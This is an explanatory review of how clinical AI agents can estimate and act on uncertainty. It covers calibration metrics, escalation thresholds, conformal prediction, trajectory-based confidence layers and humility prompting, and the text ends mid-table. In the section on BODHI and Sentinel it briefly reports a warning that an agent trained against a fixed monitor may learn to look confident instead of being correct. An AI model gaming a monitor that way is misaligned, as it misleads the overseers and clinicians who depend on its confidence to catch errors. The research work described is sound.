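# Whether clinical AI agents need uncertainty handling built into their reasoning

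## Clinical agents and the uncertainty in their decisions

A clinical AI agent is a software system that works through a medical task in several steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM) with access to tools such as a search of the patient's record, a laboratory ordering system or an image classifier. Conventional decision support maps a fixed input to an output, such as an X-ray to a probability of pneumonia, whereas an agent also has to decide what to look at next. Ardic (2026) describes such systems as planning toward a goal, using tools and adjusting to intermediate results. Ardic treats memory as optional and human oversight as a safeguard around the system rather than one of its capabilities. The scoping review *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. Under that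 definition, an agent breaks a task down, retrieves records, calls other models and revises its result, so a language model that answers a medical question in one go does not qualify.

At any of those steps, the agent may not know enough. Researchers disagree about whether an estimate of uncertainty has to guide the agent while it works, whether developers can add one afterwards, or whether something other than the language model should handle the uncertainty.

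### One patient, from complaint to decision

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man writes to a clinic's intake agent that he has had a burning feeling behind his breastbone since dinner. This could be reflux or acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart muscle suddenly drops. The agent asks whether the pain comes on with effort, and he replies that he was out of breath on the stairs but puts that down to being unfit. A tool returns an automatic summary of his record, which lists no heart disease. The agent orders an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The ECG looks normal, and the troponin result is pending. While the agent drafts its reply, the man adds that his jaw aches.

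*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated healthcare workflows, allows an agent four actions: answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. An agent that abstains leaves the request unanswered for lack of evidence. An agent that escalates brings in a human clinician, which is a very different outcome for a man with chest pain and an aching jaw.

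Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, wrote this loop down formally. At each turn the agent draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the latest observation. The patient or a tool sends back a new observation, and a fixed rule updates the state. The state holds the log of the conversation, which the agent can read in full, and the databases behind the tools, which it can see only through the calls it makes. The trajectory is the whole sequence of actions, observations and states up to the final decision. If one measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity that is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes, the total splits into a sum:

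U(trajectory) = U(opening request) + Σ [ U(action) + U(observation) ]

with one bracket for each turn. Each term is conditional on what came before it. Research on single questions and answers mostly covers one term of this sum, the uncertainty of the answer given the question. For the man with chest pain, the observation terms may well matter more, and Oh and colleagues point out that an agent has no simple way to estimate them, because patients and laboratory systems produce their replies by processes quite unlike the agent's own.

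### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the patient's account. Breathlessness on the stairs may come from poor fitness or from too little blood reaching the heart, and people play symptoms down. The contradictions that Zheng and colleagues write into their episodes include patients who minimize objectively worrying findings.

Missing test results are another source of uncertainty. If a patient's troponin result is pending, for example, an agent would be making up a result if it treated the absence of an abnormal value as a normal value.

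Tool replies add more uncertainty. The record summary may be out of date because it predates a cardiologist's letter, it may contradict another document, or it may omit doubt that the original note expressed. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, measures how often language models turn a phrase such as "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" when they summarize or rewrite. Some tools are predictive models with their own error rates, such as the chest X-ray classifier that Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) connected to an agent in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*.

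The model may also have learned too little about how coronary disease presents in certain patients, or learned a guideline that has since changed, and the man's chart won't show either problem.

These sources of uncertainty compound one another. Once the agent has accepted "no heart disease" from a stale summary, it is more likely to read the aching jaw as a dental complaint and ask about the teeth next. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a constructed example of the same pattern, in which a clinical agent relies on outdated evidence, drafts advice on adjusting a medication and does not escalate the case.

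The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each source of uncertainty with a response. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and missing knowledge calls for a search or a handover. An unreliable tool calls for a repeated query or a second source, and an error that has spread through the run calls for a new plan or a return to an earlier point. These differences are a strong reason to doubt that a single confidence score is enough. An agent can't tell from a confidence of 0.6 whether to ask another question or check the date on the record summary.

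### Noise, ignorance and what a question can settle

Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the case itself, and it remains however good the model is. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could in principle reduce. For example, some 58-year-old men who write only that their chest burns after dinner have acute coronary syndrome, but most do not. No model can distinguish the two groups from that sentence alone, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model was also trained on very few such messages, its estimate of the proportion with the syndrome may be off, which is epistemic uncertainty.

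Lin and colleagues set out the distinction mathematically. For many versions of a model, all compatible with the training data, the entropy of their average prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much the versions disagree (the epistemic part). If two versions both put the probability of acute coronary syndrome at 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement. The final probability is the same in both cases, but a better-informed model would help only in the second.

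A deployed LLM is a single version, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all of the model's ignorance as noise in the case. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as several fine-tuned variants of one model.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the two categories have problems even in theory. Their example is a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses remaining, and both definitions have serious defenders.

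Their second objection matters more for the clinic. In a conversation, "irreducible" uncertainty can become reducible because the agent can ask questions. The vagueness of "my chest burns" is aleatoric for a system that must answer after one message, but an agent can clear up part of it by asking whether the burning comes on with effort. Uncertainty that seemed reducible can also turn out to be permanent, for example if the man cannot remember when the pain began.

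For an agent, it is more useful to distinguish uncertainty that an available action can reduce from uncertainty that no available action can. Whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on the tools, the patient and the timing. For example, questioning a patient cannot replace a troponin result, but the agent can get the result by waiting for the laboratory.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination, a separate property, is the degree to which right answers receive higher scores than wrong ones. Three measures are common in the literature, and an example with ten answers can show how they differ.

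Suppose an agent gives ten diagnoses, each with a confidence of 0.9, and seven are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence and averages this gap across the groups, weighted by group size. All ten diagnoses fall in one group, so the ECE is also 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

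| Confidence on the same ten answers (seven right, three wrong) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on the right ones, 0.6 on the wrong ones | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the three patients with a wrong diagnosis. Those patients can be identified without a mistake from the third row, even though it has the worst calibration error of the three rows. A claim that an agent "knows when it is wrong" could refer to calibration or to how well its wrong diagnoses can be identified, and a method that improves one may leave the other unchanged.

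ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the confidence scores. If 0.6 and 0.8 fall into one wide group, the third row has an average confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.7, so its ECE drops from 0.32 to 0.04 with no change in the answers. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores better.

All three measures require answers to be labeled right or wrong. In medicine, the labels may come from a panel of physicians, the diagnoses recorded in a dataset or, as in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, a policy written by one author. Such labels often do not exist for the steps in the middle of a trajectory, and even if each step is well calibrated, the full run may not be.

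### From a probability to an action

Let *p* be the probability that the man with chest pain needs a clinician now. Suppose a missed escalation costs 5, an unnecessary one costs 1 and a correct choice costs nothing. If the agent keeps the case, its expected cost is 5*p*. If it escalates, the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Escalation is cheaper when

5*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/6.

The agent should therefore escalate a patient who probably does not need it. In general, the threshold probability for escalating is the loss from an unnecessary escalation divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a missed one. If a missed escalation is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold falls to 1/11.

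Small changes in how decisions are scored move the threshold. Zheng and colleagues use the same 5 to 1 costs but also credit every correct decision with 1 point. Keeping the case then yields (1 − *p*) − 5*p*, escalating yields *p* − (1 − *p*), and the two are equal at *p* = 1/4. They state that their ratio estimates neither clinical harm nor the cost of staff time. The rule also assumes that the clinician is always right. Lin and colleagues review a refinement from the literature on learning to defer that drops this assumption. The system hands a case over when its own expected loss exceeds the human expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

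Poor calibration affects the patient when it puts *p* on the wrong side of the threshold. If the agent estimates *p* at 0.10 for a group of patients of whom 25% need a clinician, it handles them all itself, with an expected loss of 1.25 per patient, compared with 0.75 if it had escalated them.

An agent can also ask a question before deciding. Suppose *p* is 0.15, just under 1/6, so keeping the case has an expected loss of 0.75. The agent expects a "yes" to the question about effort with probability 0.25, which would raise *p* to 0.45, and a "no" otherwise, which would lower it to 0.05. It would escalate after a "yes", with an expected loss of 0.55, and keep the case after a "no", with an expected loss of 0.25. The average is 0.325, so asking reduces the expected loss by 0.425 and is worthwhile if the loss from time and delay is smaller than that. A question about antacids might settle whether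 the trouble is reflux or gastritis but leave *p* at 0.15 whatever the man says. The answer would make the agent more certain of its diagnosis without improving this decision. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for a different kind of diagnostic planner on this mismatch, using reflux and acute coronary syndrome as its example.

### Where uncertainty can be handled

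Developers can intervene at six places.

| Place | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Training | Developers adjust the model so that it expresses doubt, asks or abstains where its knowledge runs out |
| Planning during the run | An estimate of uncertainty or risk selects the next question and decides when to stop |
| The prompt | Instructions tell the model to look for gaps and contradictions and to state a confidence |
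| Correction of the final score | A map fitted on cases with known answers turns, say, a stated 0.9 into 0.7 |
| A separate component | Other software reads the agent's output, its trajectory or the raw data and estimates whether the result is right |
| The clinician | A person takes over the cases that the system hands on, or reviews its work |

Lin and colleagues describe a simple way to train a model to express how certain it is. Developers ask the model a set of questions, add an expression of certainty to those it answers correctly and an expression of uncertainty to those it gets wrong, and train the model further on both groups. Honesty is then measured against what that particular model knows, rather than how hard people find the question.

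Changing the prompt is the easiest way to intervene. Zheng and colleagues give their models a checklist that covers missing, stale and conflicting information and warning signs that arrive late. They also tell the models that a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one. Each model replies with an action and a verbalized confidence between 0 and 1.

Real systems often handle uncertainty in several places. The planner by Zhou and colleagues keeps running probabilities for the candidate diseases, simulates the possible answers to each question and compares the expected benefit of asking with the cost. Its risk estimate also includes a correction that the developers fitted beforehand by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out cases to set an error margin. Zheng and colleagues test a small rule-based controller outside the language model. It reads the case text and the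 model's stated confidence, and can overrule the model's chosen action before anyone carries it out. One useful distinction among such hybrids is whether the uncertainty estimate can still change what the agent asks next.

### Three positions

Oh et al. and Lin et al. want uncertainty handling built into the agent, so that an estimate made during the run changes what the agent asks, does or decides next. They consider a score on the final answer too late, because the agent may already have skipped the decisive question or acted on an outdated record.

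Some argue that developers can add uncertainty handling afterwards, without changing the agent's reasoning. Developers would prompt the model for a confidence score and calibrate it on cases with known answers. The calibrated score would then determine which cases the agent answers and which go to a clinician.

Hauke and colleagues would have the language model do none of the numerical work. They think a specialist model or a separate confidence layer should compute the uncertainty and pass the agent a finished decision, such as a flag that marks an X-ray finding as unreliable.

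## The case for adding uncertainty handling afterwards

A hospital that buys a clinical agent usually can't change the language model inside it. The vendor keeps the model's weights, and the interface may return only text. But the hospital can use past cases with known answers to check and correct the agent's confidence scores. It can also place a second program between the agent and the clinician. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested such a program in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* and concluded more generally that reliability "does not have to be built into the agent".

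### Leaving a tested agent alone

The best argument for adding uncertainty handling afterwards is that the right confidence depends on where the agent works. Suppose an agent flags messages that need a clinician. It catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In an emergency department where 25% of messages need a clinician, 75% of its flags are right. On a clinic's web portal where only 3% of messages need one, 22% of its flags are right. The agent behaves identically in both places, so any single confidence value that a vendor trains into the model will be wrong in at least one of them. A hospital can get the right value by fitting a correction to its own cases, and can refit it when its mix of patients changes.

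A separate correction is also easier to audit. It may be a small classifier or a one-parameter curve, and an auditor can test it on fresh cases without access to the agent's internals. Retraining the agent to be more cautious may change its questions, tool calls and diagnoses as well as its confidence. Earlier test results would then describe a system no longer in use.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) adds some practical constraints. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. A run with many tool calls can be too expensive to repeat ten times to see whether the answers agree. Trajectories with known outcomes are costly to collect and go out of date as models and tools change. This last constraint also weakens the case for local refitting, because the vendor may update the underlying model even if the hospital leaves its agent unchanged.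 A correction fitted to the earlier model may then no longer apply.

### Two ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A classifier gives each possible answer *k* a raw score *z*, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number *T*:

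p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the logits for reflux, acute coronary syndrome and gastritis are 3, 1 and 0. With *T* = 1 the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With *T* = 2 they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Developers try values of *T* on held-out cases and keep the one that gives the correct diagnoses the highest probability overall. An overconfident model gets a *T* above 1. Reflux remains the most likely diagnosis at every value of *T*, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

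If developers can get only a stated confidence *c* from a closed model, they can apply the same correction to the log odds of *c*, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). A stated confidence of 0.95 has log odds of 2.94. Dividing by 2.12 gives 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80.

Isotonic regression drops the assumption that one number can describe the whole error. It requires only that a higher score never lead to a lower corrected probability. Suppose an agent has 20 held-out cases at each of four scores:

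| Stated confidence | Share correct | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.80 |

Accuracy drops from the 0.7 group to the 0.8 group, so the method merges the two and assigns both their average accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never drops as confidence rises. The resulting step function can fit irregular overconfidence that a single temperature would miss, but it needs more data because a step based on 20 patients is a rough estimate. Both methods assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones.

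### A set of answers with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction produces a set of diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate, rather than correcting a probability.

In an example with 99 held-out patients whose diagnoses are known and an error rate of 10%, each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the agent gave the true diagnosis a low probability. The method then takes the 90th smallest score. Its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out patients and α is the error rate, which gives 100 × 0.9 = 90.

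If the 90th score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the agent gives the man with chest pain probabilities of 0.55 for reflux, 0.25 for acute coronary syndrome, 0.12 for gastritis and 0.08 for a strained muscle, his set contains reflux and acute coronary syndrome. A hospital could require that a clinician review any set containing a dangerous diagnosis.

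The guarantee follows from a counting argument. It assumes that the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 100 patients could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 ranks, ignoring ties. It falls at or below the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The argument doesn't require an accurate or calibrated model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

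The 90% is an average over patients. If a tenth of them have acute coronary syndrome, the sets could contain the true diagnosis for only 60% of that group and a little over 93% of everyone else, and the guarantee would still hold. A clinic that cares most about missing heart attacks would have to calibrate separately on patients who had them.

Exchangeability is harder to ensure with agents than with classifiers, because an agent partly creates its own inputs. Suppose the developers collect their 99 scores from conversations in which the agent always asked five questions, then let it stop as soon as the set shrinks to one diagnosis. Some conversations now end after two questions, and the scores determine which ones. The final scores no longer come from the process that produced the 99, so 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed. An agent that carries notes from one patient to the next can also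 break exchangeability.

Developers can restore the guarantee by freezing the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, and scoring complete runs on held-out patients. This is difficult in practice because stored records don't contain answers to questions that nobody asked at the time. Developers would need live or simulated patients, and a guarantee based on simulated patients covers only the simulation. Calibrating each step separately doesn't solve the problem. With a 10% error rate at each of five steps, the chance of at least one error in the run can be as high as 50%.

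### What rescaling cannot do

If a model is right 80% of the time but always states a confidence of 0.95, temperature scaling or isotonic regression can correct that score to 0.80. The corrected score is calibrated, but it can't be used to identify wrong answers because it is the same for every answer. The flat 0.7 on the ten diagnoses earlier had the same limitation.

This limit applies to any strictly increasing correction, because it keeps every pair of cases in the same order and AUROC depends only on that order. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can create ties, as it did with 0.7 and 0.8 in the table. Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are three or more possible answers, because the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other answers.

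*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such corrections achieve. The experiments mainly use BioBERT and PubMedBERT, which are small text classifiers rather than agents, on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with the exam keys as reference answers. The added layer runs each question through the model 15 times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and averages the predictions. It then applies temperature scaling to the average and refers the question to a human if the resulting confidence is too low. Confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, so it is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

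The table below shows PubMedBERT's results on 3,683 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. The two middle columns use a confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Version | ECE | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.255 | 54% | 57% | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.081 | 22% | 72% | 0.375 |
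| Full layer | 0.023 | 10% | 82% | 0.392 |

The last column measures how well each system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. It gives the average error rate as the system answers its most confident cases first and then progressively more, so lower is better. The layer did not improve this measure, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, and the risk-coverage curves for the different methods nearly coincide. The unmodified model would therefore have been about as accurate as the full layer if it had answered only the tenth of the questions on which it was most confident. The layer's contribution is to make confidence scores match accuracy more closely, so that an answer right at a threshold of 0.7 now has roughly a 70% chance of being correct.

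The same caution applies to their most striking result. When they moved PubMedBERT to questions from the US medical licensing exam without further training, it made confident errors on about 21% of the items that their keyword rules classed as severe. The layer cut this to 0.2%. But at a threshold of 0.7, it answered only about 25 of the 973 questions (2.6%), and 54% of those answers were right. This behavior is safe mostly because the layer declined to answer almost every question. The layer's average confidence also barely changed when the researchers corrupted numbers and vital signs in the questions, so it missed a kind of error that matters in dosing.

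A correction needs information that the original score lacks to find wrong answers. Even the type of question can help. Suppose the model that always states 0.95 is right on 95% of questions about drug doses, which make up two thirds of its work, and on 50% of questions about images. It is still right 80% of the time overall. Correcting each type separately gives confidences of 0.95 and 0.50 and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81, even though the model's own confidence adds no information.

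### Reading the trajectory

An agent's trajectory contains much more information of this kind. Song and colleagues used it in Sentinel, a confidence layer for agents that answer questions about a hospital database. Such an agent writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, runs it, looks at the result and revises. In one of their examples, a question concerns only the patient's current hospital stay, but the agent pools data from all earlier admissions and presents a wrong value as fact. In another, the database doesn't contain the information, and the agent takes an answer from an unrelated field.

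The agent doesn't control everything in its log. The database returns error messages and empty results, and some queries refer to columns that don't exist. Sentinel has two small text classifiers that read the log from the start and after every step. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other whether the run will end in a correct answer. To train them, the researchers cut recorded runs into partial logs and labeled each with the outcome of the full run. Before an answer goes out, another model combines the second classifier's estimate with ten measured features, such as the share of queries that failed, and isotonic regression corrects the result.

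As with escalation, the threshold for delivering an answer depends on the penalties for errors. A correct answer or a correct refusal scores 1 point, an unnecessary refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Sentinel therefore delivers an answer only if the estimated probability that the answer is correct is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.9 for λ = 9.

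The questions came from EHRSQL, a benchmark that runs on a de-identified intensive care database. Song and colleagues used 6,179 questions for training, 2,160 for calibration and 2,101 for a single final test, and no question template appeared in more than one group. They tested five agents, all built on models from 2024 or early 2025. In the final test, the corrected estimates had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the raw ones.

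Ranking also improved, which rescaling alone could not have achieved. For the agent on GPT-4o, the second classifier had an AUROC of 0.705 using the question alone and 0.762 using the full trajectory. For the agent on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.920.

The layer's effect on decisions depended on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Without the layer, the GPT-4o agent answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those right. With the layer and λ = 1, it answered 55% and got 69% of those right, and its average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. Refusing every question would score 0.03. At λ = 9, the agent scored −3.02 without the layer and 0.03 with it, the same as refusing every question. Only three of its answers in the final test had an estimated probability of being right above 0.9. Adding a layer of this kind can't make an agent good enough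 for a high-stakes task, though it can reveal that the agent isn't.

These numbers also depend on how the answers were marked. When an answer didn't match the reference exactly, GPT-4o-mini, which is also the model behind one of the five agents, judged whether the two were equivalent. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments. They agreed with each other on 93, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 69 of those 93. If only exact matches count as correct, the GPT-4o agent's advantage at λ = 1 over refusing every question shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03.

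Song and colleagues also note that they used one benchmark and one database, trained the classifiers with a single random seed, and did not compare Sentinel with any other confidence method. Each new agent needs its own recorded runs and its own classifiers. Refitting at each hospital therefore takes far more work than with temperature scaling, since a hospital might have to collect and mark thousands of runs.

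Their most serious worry is that the signal may be weaker in newer models. The layer worked best on the two agents that failed most conspicuously, with AUROCs of about 0.92, because their logs were full of errors and hasty inventions. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and current models' failures may be even harder to distinguish, so I would not assume the 0.762 holds for them.

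### Checking the claims one by one

Confidence Reasoning Graphs, the method by King and colleagues, estimate confidence from the text of one finished trajectory, without recorded runs or access to the model's internals. A language model splits the claim that the agent accomplished its task into smaller claims that must all be true. It then attaches evidence from the trajectory to each of the smallest claims and marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. In a separate call, a model estimates the probability of each of these claims. The final confidence is the product of the estimates.

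For the man with chest pain, the claims might be that the agent considered every symptom he reported (0.95), that the record summary was current (0.6) and that the reply did not treat the pending troponin as normal (0.9). The product is 0.51, and a reviewer can see that the summary is the main reason it is low. This is an advantage over a bare score because the reviewer knows what to check.

Multiplying the claims' probabilities assumes that the claims are independent given the trajectory. If three claims at 0.9 all rest on the same document and are true or false together, the probability that all three are true is 0.9, but the product is 0.73. The estimates are also verbalized confidences, which King and colleagues say are often too high when a model judges a whole run at once. They expect narrower claims with cited evidence to be easier to judge.

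They tested the method on software repair, office workflows and other long tasks that require specialized skills, with agents on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Each benchmark's automatic checker determined whether a run succeeded. The method had the lowest calibration error and Brier score on all three benchmarks, and its best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate. One rival method, based on the word probabilities of a substitute model, looked well calibrated but, like the model that always outputs 0.80, did little or no better than chance at ranking successful runs above failed ones.

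None of the tasks was clinical, which matters because a software test can show that a repair failed, but a wrong diagnosis may look fine throughout the trajectory. If the record summary omits a cardiologist's letter and nothing else in the run mentions it, no reader of the trajectory can detect the omission, however carefully it splits the claims.

### Asking the model to doubt itself

Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and there is some reason to expect it to work. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), a study of agents that encounter conflicting information, cites research suggesting that models often retain uncertainty even after later training has pushed them toward confident answers, and that a prompt can bring some of it out.

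BODHI is the most developed clinical example. Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, published it in BMJ Health and Care Informatics. The model handles each case in two passes. As The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* describes them, the first pass classifies the task, estimates the model's uncertainty, lists missing information, drafts one or two clarifying questions and notes warning signs that call for escalation. The second pass writes the reply to the clinician. A matrix of confidence and complexity sets its stance, and Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the project's website, names the four quadrants:

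| | Routine case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Clarify and review | Escalate and reframe |

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, OpenAI's set of difficult health conversations, in which a language model grades replies using criteria written by physicians. They ran two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, with five random seeds each. With BODHI, the share of replies with clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall quality rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The Brighter Side of News reports that overall scores went from 2.5% to 19.1% and from 0.0% to 2.2%, respectively, while communication quality fell by about 12 points for both models.

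The models' behavior changed greatly, but it is less clear that they became better at identifying when they lack enough information. A model that asks a question in 97.3% of cases hardly distinguishes between them. That may be right for these 200 cases, and Critical Data says that the models should have asked in nearly all of them. A fairer test of the matrix would include cases that need no question and count the unnecessary questions. HealthBench also grades a single reply, so no patient answered the questions, and the results can't show whether the answers would have improved diagnoses.

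The reported effect sizes also need careful interpretation. Arslan and colleagues give a Cohen's d of 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's quality gain. Cohen's d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, so a gain of 16.6 points implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Scores on individual cases vary much more. The figure probably reflects how similar the repeated runs were, and is weak evidence of how consistently individual patients would benefit.

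Critical Data calls the results preliminary. According to MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, the team is now building the framework into systems based on MIMIC, a large hospital database, and introducing it to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system.

Other studies report more limited benefits from prompting. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, prompts made agents express more humility but did not consistently make them more accurate. *Possible or Definite?* found that instructions to preserve words such as "possible" helped but did not solve the problem. The rewritten texts still scored around 82% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so an ordinary quality check might not catch the lost uncertainty. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical question answering, attributes the lack of humility to a bias in the models that prompt engineering cannot easily remove. This claim is based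 on preliminary tests with varied instructions, which are weak evidence against a structured procedure like BODHI.

### Whether a first pass is still "afterwards"

BODHI's first pass runs before the clinician sees anything and determines whether the reply answers, asks or escalates, which makes BODHI a form of built-in uncertainty handling. It counts as "afterwards" only in the sense that developers can add it to a finished model. In *Beyond overconfidence*, an earlier paper on BODHI, Cajas Ordoñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) want curiosity and humility at the center of system design, so the framework's designers do not present it as an afterthought either.

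The word "afterwards" covers two claims: that developers needn't retrain the model, and that they can wait until the agent has finished before estimating its uncertainty. BODHI supports only the first. If its gains hold up, they are evidence for acting on uncertainty earlier.

Sentinel falls in between, because it can refuse a question before the agent's first step or stop a run that is likely to fail, but it never suggests a different query. These interventions saved 13% of the GPT-4o agent's steps at λ = 1 with no loss in score. That may be enough for a database question, since a clinician who gets no answer can look the number up another way. For the man with chest pain, a layer could hold back a bad reply and send the case to a nurse, but it could not ask him whether the pain comes on with effort, so the nurse would start from an incomplete history.

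Song and colleagues suggest, as a next step, using the confidence score to guide what the agent does, for instance by running a doubtful case again and choosing among the results. They also warn that an agent trained against a fixed monitor may learn to look confident instead of being correct. Even without such training, if the score influences the agent's next question, the resulting trajectories will differ from those on which developers calibrated the score. The hospital would then have to test the agent and the layer together, and would lose much of the convenience of adding the layer afterwards.

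## The case for estimating uncertainty outside the language model

A confidence layer that reads an agent's log can use only what the log contains. If an X-ray classifier reports fluid around the left lung with a score of 0.97, the log doesn't show whether the training data included thousands of similar images or none. Supporters of the third position therefore want a specialist model or a fixed rule, closer to the data, to estimate the uncertainty and give the agent a decision such as "confirm this finding first". The agent can then order an ultrasound before it commits to a diagnosis.

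### Switching off parts of a classifier

Hauke and colleagues tested this design with a chest X-ray classifier, a vision transformer of about 21 million parameters. It estimates the probability of eight findings: an enlarged heart, pulmonary congestion, and three findings assessed separately on each side (effusion, opacities and collapsed lung tissue). They trained it on 137,593 images and measured its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which MedBayes-Lite also uses for its 15 passes.

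Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout also uses it when the trained network makes predictions. The classifier first processes an X-ray with every unit working, which gives the prediction. It then processes the same X-ray 30 more times with a dropout rate of 10%. The standard deviation of those 30 outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

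For example, two X-rays might both get a prediction of 0.95 for effusion. On the first, the 30 outputs all lie between 0.93 and 0.97. On the second, they range from 0.40 to 0.99, so the prediction depends heavily on which units are active. Each pass acts as a slightly different version of the model, and the spread approximates the disagreement between versions, which cannot be measured from a single deployed language model. But all 30 versions come from one training run, and if they all learned the same mistake, the spread will be small even though the prediction is wrong.

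Hauke and colleagues trained ten classifiers on between 0.1% and 100% of the images to check that the spread reflects ignorance. More data reduced the average spread. The spread rose when training went on so long that the classifiers began to do worse on new images, even though individual predictions stayed close to 0 or 1.

Those are averages over 34,860 images, but an agent needs an estimate for one patient. Ranking individual predictions by their distance from 0.5 gave an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting the classifier's errors. Adding the dropout uncertainty raised it to 0.77, a statistically solid but small gain.

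### Raw numbers or a flag

The researchers then gave 500 test cases to an agent built on GPT-5.1, four times each. The agent received information from either the prediction alone or the prediction and its uncertainty, as either raw numbers or a flag that marked each finding "elevated risk" or "normal". The raw version with uncertainty included the standard deviation and some reference values, so that the agent could judge whether the deviation was large or small. The rest of the prompt was identical. For each finding, the agent either committed to the classifier's prediction or escalated by ordering a specific check, such as a radiologist's second reading, an ultrasound or a CT scan.

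The flag came from a logistic regression that estimated the chance that a prediction was wrong. The researchers set the cutoff at the value that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation images.

| With uncertainty included | Raw numbers | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors that the agent caught | 63% | 79% |
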